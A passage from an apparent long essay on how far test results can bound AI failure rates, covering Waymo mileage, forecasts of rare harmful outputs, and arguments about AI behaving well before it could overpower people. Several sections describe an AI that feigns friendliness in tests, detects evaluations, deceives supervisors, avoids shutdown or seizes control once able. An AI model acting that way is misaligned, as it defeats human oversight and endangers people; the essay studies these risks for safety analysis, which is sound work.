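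Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that the makers of such a system would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

### The miles that self-driving cars need

Cars make a fairer test case than airliners because human drivers set a less demanding standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

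| Claim to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if no failure occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, when it is in fact 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

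The first row uses the formula for passed tests, counting each mile as one test. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving to demonstrate the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before selling them.

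Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the first figure. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is ample mileage for comparing injury rates. By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and a study by the American insurers' research institute found 81% fewer over 50 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give a figure for deaths alone. It also gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers, after the decision to release the cars.

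If nobody had died in those 271.3 million miles, the ceiling would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A single death would raise it to 1.75. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on a Tucson news site, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo from behind, falling into the road and being struck by another car. The human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one, even though few people would blame the Waymo.

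### What each assumption costs when it fails

All these bounds depend on the conditions granted at the start, and each of them can fail.

**The tests come from the conditions of use.** Suppose the tests leave out a kind of use that makes up 1% of real uses, and the system always fails on it. The system can pass a million tests and still fail 1% of the time, so a billion uses a day would bring 10 million failures instead of at most 3,000. More tests of the same kind would not change this. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers areas where it practically never snows. The comparison therefore offers little guidance about driving on a motorway in a blizzard. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. A chatbot's conditions of use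 also include people who try to make it fail and who change their approach when an attempt doesn't work.

The ceiling on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. An evaluator might build 10,000 tests by rewording 100 prompts 100 times each. If the model treats all the rewordings of a prompt alike, the evaluator has only 100 independent results, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.03%.

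Inferring a system's reliability from a run of passed tests assumes that the system stays the same. If a model passes a million tests, fails one, and is retrained to remove the fault, the million passes are evidence about the old version, as they would be if an AI had rewritten itself. Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run of the repaired program without failures. If the new version has passed 10,000 tests, those tests by themselves support a ceiling of three in ten thousand on its failure rate. Waymo's record has the same weakness, since it pools many versions of the software going back to 2019.

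**The 3/n ceiling on the failure rate assumes that testers recognise every failure.** If a grader notices only one failure in ten, the ceiling rises to 30/n. If the grader never notices a certain kind of failure, such as a skilful lie, no number of passes limits how often it could occur. Summary figures can also lead people to overlook failures. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the safety engineer Phil Koopman's complaint that such figures can understate the importance of unusual cases and minor incidents.

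### Bounds and forecasts for language models

Researchers have started to calculate bounds of this kind for language models. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes three such systems. C³LLM estimates the risk that a model misbehaves over the course of a conversation, and has found failures that single-question tests miss. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion. With no failures, the one-sided version is the bound derived above. Lumos is a programming language in which an evaluator can describe a range of prompts and then run statistical tests over it. BEAVER's bounds are deterministic, so they have no sampling error, but they apply only to certain properties that a program can check, such as whether the output has the right format or leaks personal data. All three systems require someone to specify the distribution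 of inputs first, and the bound holds for that distribution.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer may still have had some chance of producing a dangerous one. Their method relies on this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

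The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that −log p will shrink as a power of n, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of e^−10, or 0.0045%, and the worst in a thousand has e^−5, or 0.7%. The exponent has halved as the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of 8%, and the worst in 100,000 will have one of 29%. An evaluator who asked each of the thousand queries once would very probably have seen only safe answers.

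They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure the developer. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. When forecasting how common bad queries would be, the new method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of thousands.

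They also varied developers' instructions to a model and tested whether it would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it can act freely.

This improves on counting passes because the evaluator gets a warning before anything has gone wrong, but it still depends on assumptions. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation queries and the later ones from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this is only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked the trend at that size. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation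 in 1993, writing that a software reliability model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at extremely low ones.

### What "high confidence" can mean

A tester who claims high confidence in a system may mean that the confidence level is high or that the failure rate is low. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. After n passes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 11.5/n at 99.999%, so establishing the same bound at the higher level takes fewer than four times as many tests. Lowering the bound a thousandfold at the same confidence level takes a thousand times as many.

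When Yudkowsky said he would happily take a 99.999% chance of success, he was talking about the probability that one AI, switched on once, turns out well. Tests provide a rate over many uses, which applies to a single momentous use only if that use resembles the tested ones.

The confidence level also leaves out any doubt about the assumptions, because it accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating separately how likely the assumptions are to hold, and cautiously treating the system as having failed if they don't. A tester who sees a 1% chance that the tests were unlike the conditions of use then can't claim more than 99% confidence overall, however many tests the system has passed. A million passes would justify a statement such as "With 95% confidence, this version fails fewer than three times in a million uses of the kind we sampled,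 counting the failures we know how to recognise."

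## Why tests before superintelligence may not settle behaviour after it

A million passed tests support a bound on how often a system fails in uses of the kind the testers sampled. For a superintelligence, the uses that matter most are the ones in which it could overpower humanity if it chose to, and nobody can sample those in advance. Some writers conclude that no amount of earlier testing can support a guarantee about such an AI. Their argument has five premises:

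1. A guarantee of friendliness must cover what the AI does once it could overpower people.
2. Every test result comes from before that point.
3. Conditions before and after that point differ in ways that can change how an AI behaves.
4. Tests can't decide between two hypotheses about the AI that agree on every tested case and disagree about what happens later.
5. If the AI behaves badly after that point, people may be unable to stop it, so they can't learn from the failure and try again.

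The first four premises imply that the guarantee has to rest on something besides test results. The fifth rules out the usual remedy of putting the system into use and watching what happens. Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises, so most of the disagreement is about how large the differences in premise 3 are and how much people can know about them without testing.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when an AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist correction, and "After" is the period when it could. They argue that developers have to get the AI's goals right Before, and that those goals have to stay right After.

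In one thought experiment, you want to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the job. As the country's dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from any option he had in the town.

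*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses *King Lear* to explain why good behaviour under human control may not last. Lear's two elder daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. Similarly, an AI with an ambitious aim, or one that only wants to avoid being shut down, might calculate that its best plan is to behave well in every test. The same aim could lead it to disempower humans when it gets a real chance.

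New options can also change an AI's behaviour without any deceit. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. After its release, somebody gives it red paint, and it starts painting every centimetre of the ground red. The robot had learned to prefer red ground, but it had no paint in the labyrinth, so it behaved exactly as if it had learned to find the square.

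Developers could fake the dangerous options by leading a weak AI to believe that it has a weapon and training it not to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon is noticeably different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Some models can already tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

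The AI itself will also be more capable After, and *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* suggests that it might reason with concepts that humans couldn't grasp in centuries of effort. Methods that kept a human-like AI honest could then fail without anyone noticing. The AI may also have built successors, whose internals are likely to differ from those that researchers studied. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who applies lessons from Before has to rely on an untested theory of how minds change between the two. They think the same is true of plans to have several superintelligences police one another, because such a plan must also work the first time.

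### Why the odds stay the same

Premise 4 is a consequence of Bayes' rule. Take two hypotheses about the medicine AI. According to F, it is friendly throughout. According to T, it acts in exactly the same way until it could seize permanent control of the country's hospitals, and then it seizes them. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after testing:

P(F | tests) / P(T | tests) = [P(F) / P(T)] × [P(tests | F) / P(tests | T)]

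F and T give every test result the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the tests do not change the odds.

Tests are still useful because they eliminate other hypotheses. For example, an AI that is merely careless and fails one test in a hundred would be very unlikely to pass a thousand independent tests.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Probability after 1,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
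| F: friendly throughout | 50% | 83.3% |
| T: friendly until it could seize control | 10% | 16.7% |
| Careless | 40% | 0.003% |

The engineer is right to be more confident that the AI is friendly, but the probability of T has risen in the same proportion. The odds of F to T are therefore still five to one, and no number of further passes can raise the probability of F above five in six.

This holds only if T matches F on the tests. If an AI that intended to seize control revealed that intention once in a thousand tests, 10,000 passes would practically rule it out. If it did so once in a million tests, the same 10,000 passes would lower the odds of such an AI by about 1%. How strongly the passes count against T therefore depends on how well such an AI could hide its intention, which is an empirical question.

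When the tests can't settle which hypothesis is right, the engineer's five-to-one odds must rest on something else, such as a theory of what training does to a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example of two hypotheses that fit the same cases. A network is learning to add on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4. Its training cases are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that has memorised these answers and one that has learned to add both get all three right, but only the second can be relied on to output 1 for 2 + 4.

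In experiments on tasks like this, networks often memorise the training cases early and learn the rule much later. Researchers who examined the networks' internals could see the rule forming before the networks got better at answering new questions. Evidence from inside a network can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that fit its past behaviour equally well. However, Zhao explains that the researchers could do this because they already knew what mathematical structure to look for. Zhao also warns that an explanation of a network's average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual inputs, and T would require such a pathway.

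### Bread, emeralds and unwelcome goals

Philosophers have known a general version of this problem since David Hume published his *Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread always has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument that no reasoning can justify this expectation. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic can't establish that assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Hume thought that we form such expectations by habit, a kind of natural instinct that may serve us better than reasoning would.

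In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty. He called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims disagree about the colour of the first emerald dug up after t. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't help unless we know in which respect.

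We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition contains a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the one with a date in it. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes that we can't say how complex a theory's assumptions are without also saying what counts as a direct measurement. This seems promising for emeralds, since an observer can see that a stone is green without consulting a calendar.

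F and T are like green and grue, with the chance to seize control in place of the date t. But we should worry about T more than we worry about emeralds turning blue, because an AI with unwelcome goals has a strong reason to behave well until it can get away with behaving differently, while an emerald has no reason to change colour at t.

T is a more complicated description of behaviour than F, because it contains an exception, but the goal behind that behaviour may be quite simple. An AI that wants to maximise a drug manufacturer's profit, and understands its situation, will please its testers for as long as they can switch it off. That goal contains no reference to a date or an opportunity. A general preference for simple hypotheses is therefore enough to dismiss grue emeralds, but not T.

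### Arvan's argument that testing can never suffice

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion from Goodman's riddle. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025, Arvan compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All data from before that date fit both. (The date has since passed. No AI gained power over humanity on it, so the same example works with a later one.)

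Arvan adds that programming a model with a good goal, such as doing what is best for humanity, doesn't help, because the model could have learned any of infinitely many interpretations of that goal and researchers won't know which until it acts. No model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has shown how one would behave with it. He concludes that alignment, the project of making AI systems act on human values, is a fool's errand. He also holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because far more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the data.

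This last step doesn't follow, because infinitely many hypotheses can have a small total probability. Suppose the aligned function has a probability of 1/2, and the misaligned ones have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The infinitely many misaligned functions then have a total probability of 1/2 as well. To show that misalignment is more probable, Arvan would have to show that training tends to produce it, which the number of functions that fit the data can't establish.

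Arvan thinks we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But relying on deterrence also means extrapolating from past behaviour. An AI that has responded to incentives so far may stop responding when it can no longer be punished, and by Arvan's own reasoning no earlier observation could rule this out.

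The remaining claim, that behavioural tests can't exclude every dangerous hypothesis, is correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it too. Their version is more persuasive because they also give reasons to take particular dangerous hypotheses seriously.

### A bound that becomes empty

Machine-learning researchers have a theorem about systems that leave the conditions in which they learned. They call the old conditions the source, the new ones the target, and the whole subject domain adaptation. The usual error bounds for a trained classifier don't hold across such a change, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out. Ben-David and colleagues proved one that does in 2010. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

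error in target ≤ error in source + ½d + β

Here d measures how different the two sets of conditions are, on a scale from 0 to 2. Two classifiers of the kind in use may disagree on some inputs, and those inputs may occur more often in one set of conditions than in the other. The term d is twice the largest such difference in frequency for any pair of classifiers. The term β is the smallest combined error that any single classifier of this kind could achieve in both sets of conditions. If β is large, no classifier of this kind can do well in both.

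The earlier example was a system that always fails on an untested 1% of real uses. If two classifiers can disagree on exactly those uses, the largest gap is 1% and d is 0.02. If β is also zero, the bound limits the real error rate to at most one percentage point above the tested one, which is how much worse that system does in use.

Suppose that source and target have no inputs in common, and that some pair of classifiers disagrees on every input in the target and on none in the source. The gap is then 100%, and d is 2. The theorem then puts the error rate in the target at no more than 100% plus the error in the source plus β. That is true of any system, so even with a perfect test record, the theorem gives no assurance that the system won't fail After, though it doesn't imply that it will.

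*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that d depends on how flexible the classifiers are. In one example, d is zero for classifiers that can draw only straight boundaries, because they cannot tell the source from the target, and much larger on the same data for classifiers that can draw curved ones. Similarly, a system too simple to treat the new conditions as special would have to treat them like the old ones, so earlier tests could in principle settle its later behaviour. But large neural networks are extremely flexible, and a superintelligence would certainly notice that it had become able to overpower people.

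The survey also explains how to estimate d for some kinds of classifier from samples of both sets of conditions, without knowing the correct answers. This is practical for a company that trains a program on book reviews and wants to use it on film reviews, but not for a superintelligence, because nobody has samples from After.

### Whether the argument would forbid all new technology

Every new technology has to be used in untested conditions at some point, as with the first aeroplane flight or the first dose of each drug. If the argument also ruled out those uses, it would clearly be wrong.

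The argument doesn't forbid building aeroplanes or developing drugs, because people can recover from failures in both, so premise 5 is false of them. A failed first flight kills the people on board, but others can build a better aeroplane. Drug researchers go from test tubes to animals to people, and *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* notes that the results at each stage are reasonably predictive of the next. If a stage misleads the researchers, the drug may do serious harm, but they can withdraw it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that engineers in almost any field are unused to the standard they demand for superintelligence, which they demand because the first failure could kill everyone.

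The objection is more damaging to Arvan, who relies mainly on premise 4. The LessWrong discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* begins with gravity. All our observations fit the theory that gravity will stop working next year, the theory that it will stop the year after, and so on for ever. The person who opened the discussion thought we can safely prefer the simplest theory about nature, but not about language models, because their learning algorithms can have complicated unintended effects.

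Another participant replied with the example of computer chips. In 1994, a faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime, so by Arvan's reasoning, nobody could ensure that even a division circuit works. Yet Intel adopted formal verification and, according to the reply, had gone 30 years without another major recall over a mistake in a processor's digital design.

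This is a good answer to the claim that infinitely many untested cases make reliability impossible, but it is less encouraging about AI than the writer intended. Everyone agrees what a divider should output, and its designers chose every part of the circuit, whereas nobody has an exact specification of friendliness or chose a network's individual weights. The writer also conceded that methods better than testing take a long time to develop. Programmers had wanted a better way to prevent a common class of memory errors since the 1970s, but Rust, a programming language that rules them out, has been a realistic choice for most projects for only about a decade.

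### Whether small steps would close the gap

There may be no sharp line between the periods before and after superintelligence. If capability grows gradually, developers can test each model thoroughly before building a slightly more capable one. Each new model and its circumstances will then be almost the same as those just tested, so if something starts to go wrong, developers should see a small failure before a large one.

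This is probably the best objection to the argument. In the domain-adaptation bound, d may be small at every step, and if developers test again after each step, the small allowances don't add up. Most of what people know about AI behaviour comes from a process like this, in which they learn a good deal about each generation of models from the one before.

But a small d limits only the average error. Even if only 1% of the situations a new model faces are unlike any that its developers have tested, one of them may be a real opportunity to take control, and the model needs to succeed only once. The developers also can't repeat the test after the last step, when it would be most informative.

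An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its capability grows gradually. For example, an AI might try to seize power only if it had at least a 90% chance of success. It would behave perfectly while its growing abilities raised that chance smoothly from 1% to 89%, then try to seize power once another small improvement raised it to 90%.

The gradualist can answer that not every such AI would be so patient, or so good at estimating its chances. Some would try with a 20% chance of success, fail, and alert everyone. If developers built many AIs of varying ability and some had bad goals, a few would probably give themselves away early. This expectation is reasonable, but it depends on having enough time between the first clumsy attempts and the first competent ones, and a fast intelligence explosion might leave very little. It also depends on developers stopping when they see an early attempt,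 rather than training away the visible misbehaviour and carrying on.

### What weaker systems can show

Tests on present systems provide some evidence about later ones. F and T are hypotheses about a single AI, and they are defined so that they predict the same results on its tests. But a theory about how training produces goals has consequences for many AIs, including weak ones that researchers can study safely.

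Suppose researchers put the odds at five to one that their training method is sound, meaning that it doesn't produce AIs that would eventually seize control. If the method is unsound, they think there is a 90% chance that weaker AIs trained the same way would make some clumsy attempt to seize control. If it is sound, they put that chance at 5%. They look hard and find no attempt. This result is 9.5 times as likely if the method is sound, so the odds that it is sound rise to 47.5 to one. If they had seen an attempt, the odds would have fallen to about one to 3.6.

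The tests on weaker systems have changed the odds a lot here, which the tests in the earlier example could not do, but only because the researchers had a theory about what weaker systems would do. If they had thought that weak AIs with bad goals couldn't plan at all, the absence of attempts would have meant very little. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares such research to studying human medicine with only lab mice, which is informative up to a point.

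When that essay appeared, few AI systems deceived their supervisors in the ways its author worried about, but more do now. In January 2025, Arvan wrote in Scientific American that language models deceive and hide their capacities, and that this persists through safety training. Researchers therefore have better systems to test than they used to, and also more reason to worry about those systems.

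Tests on weak AI systems provide stronger evidence against a method than for it. Developers have little reason to trust a method with a strong AI if it fails to keep a weak one honest, but if it succeeds, they still have to explain why it would also work on the strong AI despite the differences between the two.

### When theories predict what nobody has tested

Scientists sometimes predict untested cases correctly because they know laws that hold in both the old and new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but warn that an excellent theory can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested.

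In one thought experiment, aliens offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and destruction if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, and it has made a great many successful predictions. The only evidence against it is a few small anomalies, such as Mercury's orbit turning about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's laws predict. A regulator would need remarkable courage to refuse permission because of Mercury, but refusing would be right, because Newton's laws fail at such speeds. Newton's formula for the energy of motion is wrong by about two parts in a billion at the speed of the Voyager space probes, but at 90% of the speed of light the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives.

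Newton's and Einstein's theories are a natural pair of hypotheses that agree almost perfectly on ordinary tests and disagree later, so the problem isn't confined to artificial examples like grue. But the example also supports the gradualist. Before risking the delivery, physicists could accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light and see Newton's formulas fail in the laboratory. This would be a safe test at the relevant speed, because an electron obeys the same laws of motion as a spaceship. It is much harder to think of a small, safe object that could stand in for a superintelligence as the electron does for the spaceship, though Bob's town was meant to do so.

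Three engineering projects show what a prediction about untested conditions needs in order to succeed.

NASA's Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in August 2012, using a method that had never been tried before. At about 900 kilograms, the rover was too heavy for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers, so a rocket-powered "sky crane" lowered it to the ground on cords. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the air is far denser and gravity is more than two and a half times as strong. It also couldn't intervene during the landing, because radio signals took about 14 minutes to travel between the planets.

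The engineers knew how Mars differs from Earth. Earlier missions had measured its atmosphere and gravity, and the same laws of motion hold on both planets. They could also test the parts separately, for example by inflating the parachute in a wind tunnel and flying the radar on aircraft, and then combine the results in computer simulations of the complete landing. The landing as a whole was new, but they had good evidence about almost everything in it. (One success doesn't show how reliable the method was, since a landing system that fails one time in ten would usually work the first time too.)

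The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that large. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The backup computer ran the same software and failed the same way.

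The engineers here also had a good theory and knew the new rocket's flight path. But nobody had checked whether an assumption that was safe for Ariane 4 still held for Ariane 5. The official inquiry found that a feasible ground test using the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing. In fact, fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a fusion fuel. No calculation based on the designers' assumption could have revealed this. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

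In all three projects, people had to predict what would happen in conditions they hadn't fully tested. The Curiosity team knew the relevant physical laws and correctly listed the differences between test and use. The Ariane engineers knew the laws but overlooked a difference, and the designers of Castle Bravo were wrong about a nuclear reaction. The people in charge were confident enough to go ahead in all three cases, so their confidence didn't distinguish the success from the two failures.

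AI developers lack the advantages of the Curiosity team. Nobody has measured the conditions After, and no known laws predict how goals change as an AI becomes more capable. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers need to understand how a system works as a whole to anticipate how it will respond to novel inputs, and that methods that explain a system only in particular contexts usually won't provide this understanding. With it, researchers could try to predict what an AI would do if it believed it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is possible in principle, but point out that the theory behind the prediction would itself be untested After. The Mars engineers faced a much milder form of this difficulty, because physicists had tested the laws they relied on in many other settings.

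### Whether a proof escapes the argument

Premise 4 is about evidence from samples, and a proof doesn't rely on samples. If someone proved that no input makes a network produce a certain output, the proof would cover inputs that arrive both Before and After. It would rule out every version of T in which the AI produces that output, however well the AI had behaved in tests.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. For example, an AI might run another program and start hurting people if that program ever stops. To judge whether the AI is safe, the algorithm would have to determine whether the other program stops, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this result does not rule out safety proofs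 for particular AI systems. They note that the same reasoning shows there is no general method for deciding whether a program will behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators because they only have to verify the particular program they have built.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer their own argument, meant to cover particular systems. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI will be safe, the AI could run it on itself and learn the result in advance, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. Their first claim seems too strong. A person deciding what to cook can know beforehand that they won't decide to poison the guests, without knowing whether they will make pasta. Safety requires only this coarser kind of prediction, as with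 the chess program whose moves are all provably legal.

The same argument applies to the evidence for a proof's assumptions. Suppose one hypothesis is that the model behind the proof is right, and another is that it is right in every case people have observed but wrong in some case that arises after superintelligence. All past observations fit both hypotheses, so they leave the odds between them unchanged. A flawless derivation of Castle Bravo's yield would still have given the wrong answer if it treated lithium-7 as inert. A valid proof that the number fits into 16 bits on every Ariane 4 flight would not have protected Ariane 5 on its new flight path.

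Still, some assumptions are much safer to extrapolate than others. A decision theorem, which covers only how the AI chooses, assumes that the transistors work as designed. People have tested this in an enormous number of chips, and transistors don't behave differently because the program running on them has become more intelligent. But a superintelligence might find a physical effect like rowhammer that its designers had overlooked. An outcome theorem would also need assumptions about how hospitals, governments and other AIs respond once a superintelligence is acting among them. Nobody has observed these responses, so the person proving the theorem would know no more about them than the testers do.

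## Why repeated self-modification is said to need proof

Even if a superintelligence runs on ordinary transistors, its program may no longer be the one its designers wrote. If an AI changes its own code or builds its successor many times over, its goals have to stay intact through every change. Yudkowsky wants something like proof mainly because, by his calculation, small risks at each change add up over a long series.

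### How small risks add up

Suppose the medicine AI keeps rewriting its own code, and each rewrite has a chance p of corrupting the standard by which it scores its actions. If the risks are independent and nothing ever undoes a corruption, the chance that the standard survives n rewrites is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If p is one in a million, the chance that the standard has been corrupted is about 0.1% after a thousand rewrites and 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, after a million. After ten million rewrites, the chance that it is still intact is about 1 in 22,000.

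Testing each new version is an impractical way to limit the total risk. To keep the risk over a million rewrites to 1%, the risk per rewrite, p, has to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million passes in a row to support that figure for one version, and they would have to start again after every rewrite.

Proofs behave differently because they all share one source of doubt, the axioms. Say there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false in some way that matters. Whether the AI makes ten changes or a million, if it proves each one safe, the chance that bad axioms ruin the result is at most 1%, because every proof uses the same axioms. Each step still carries some risk, because a stray particle could flip a bit while the proof checker is running. But these physical faults are close to independent, so running the checker on several computers and comparing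 the results makes it extremely rare for one to go unnoticed.

### From chip design to goal systems

Yudkowsky had the core of this argument by 2005. In a mailing-list message that MIRI later quoted, he wrote that a long proof in a consistent system has "no independent sources of failure".

Yudkowsky (2006) developed the comparison with computer chips in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was replying to people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint placed on it. He answered that being able to change your goals doesn't mean you want to. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

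An AI that wants to keep its goals could still make a mistake when rewriting itself. Chip engineers have a similar worry because they can't patch a chip's 155 million transistors after it is made. They divide the work as Yudkowsky described in 2005. People choose the intermediate results, a complicated program finds a formal proof of each one, and a simple program checks every step, since people would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and it is simple enough for people to get right.

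Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might do all three jobs when it modifies itself, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals". He offered this as one possibility and did not work it out. The comparison helps his case in one way, because a proof of preservation needs no definition of friendliness, only a definition of "the same standard as before". That definition is still hard to write if the new version describes the world in different terms from the old one.

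The fullest statement of this argument is Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft paper on his research with Marcello Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent is one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. Yudkowsky wrote that each self-modification should not add a significant independent probability of catastrophe to the total. He considered statistical tests, such as an average score on a set of problems, unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. His example was a change to code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. Statistical tests would presumably be enough for a new sorting routine.

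Yudkowsky also limited the claim. He considered proof promising here because self-modification takes place, at least at first, inside a chip, where events are almost completely determined. Even there, he proposed something like proof only for certain types of change during some stages of development. He conceded that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by analogy with chess. A person who knows how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is still a long way from building a real chess computer, but a person who can't describe even that method is confused about the game.

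### Whether the risk has to keep accumulating

The exact chance of surviving n changes is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pₖ is the chance that change k corrupts the goals, given that all the earlier changes went well. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The simple formula follows only if every pₖ is the same, and there are several ways in which they might not be.

**Correlated errors.** An engineer might think the AI's method of rewriting itself is equally likely to be flawless or to corrupt the goals twice in a million changes on average. The average risk for a single change is still one in a million, but the risk over a million changes is now 43%. It never rises above 50%, however many changes the AI makes, because there is a 50% chance that the method is flawless. If the only uncertainty were whether the method always corrupts the goals or never does, a million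 changes would be no riskier than one.

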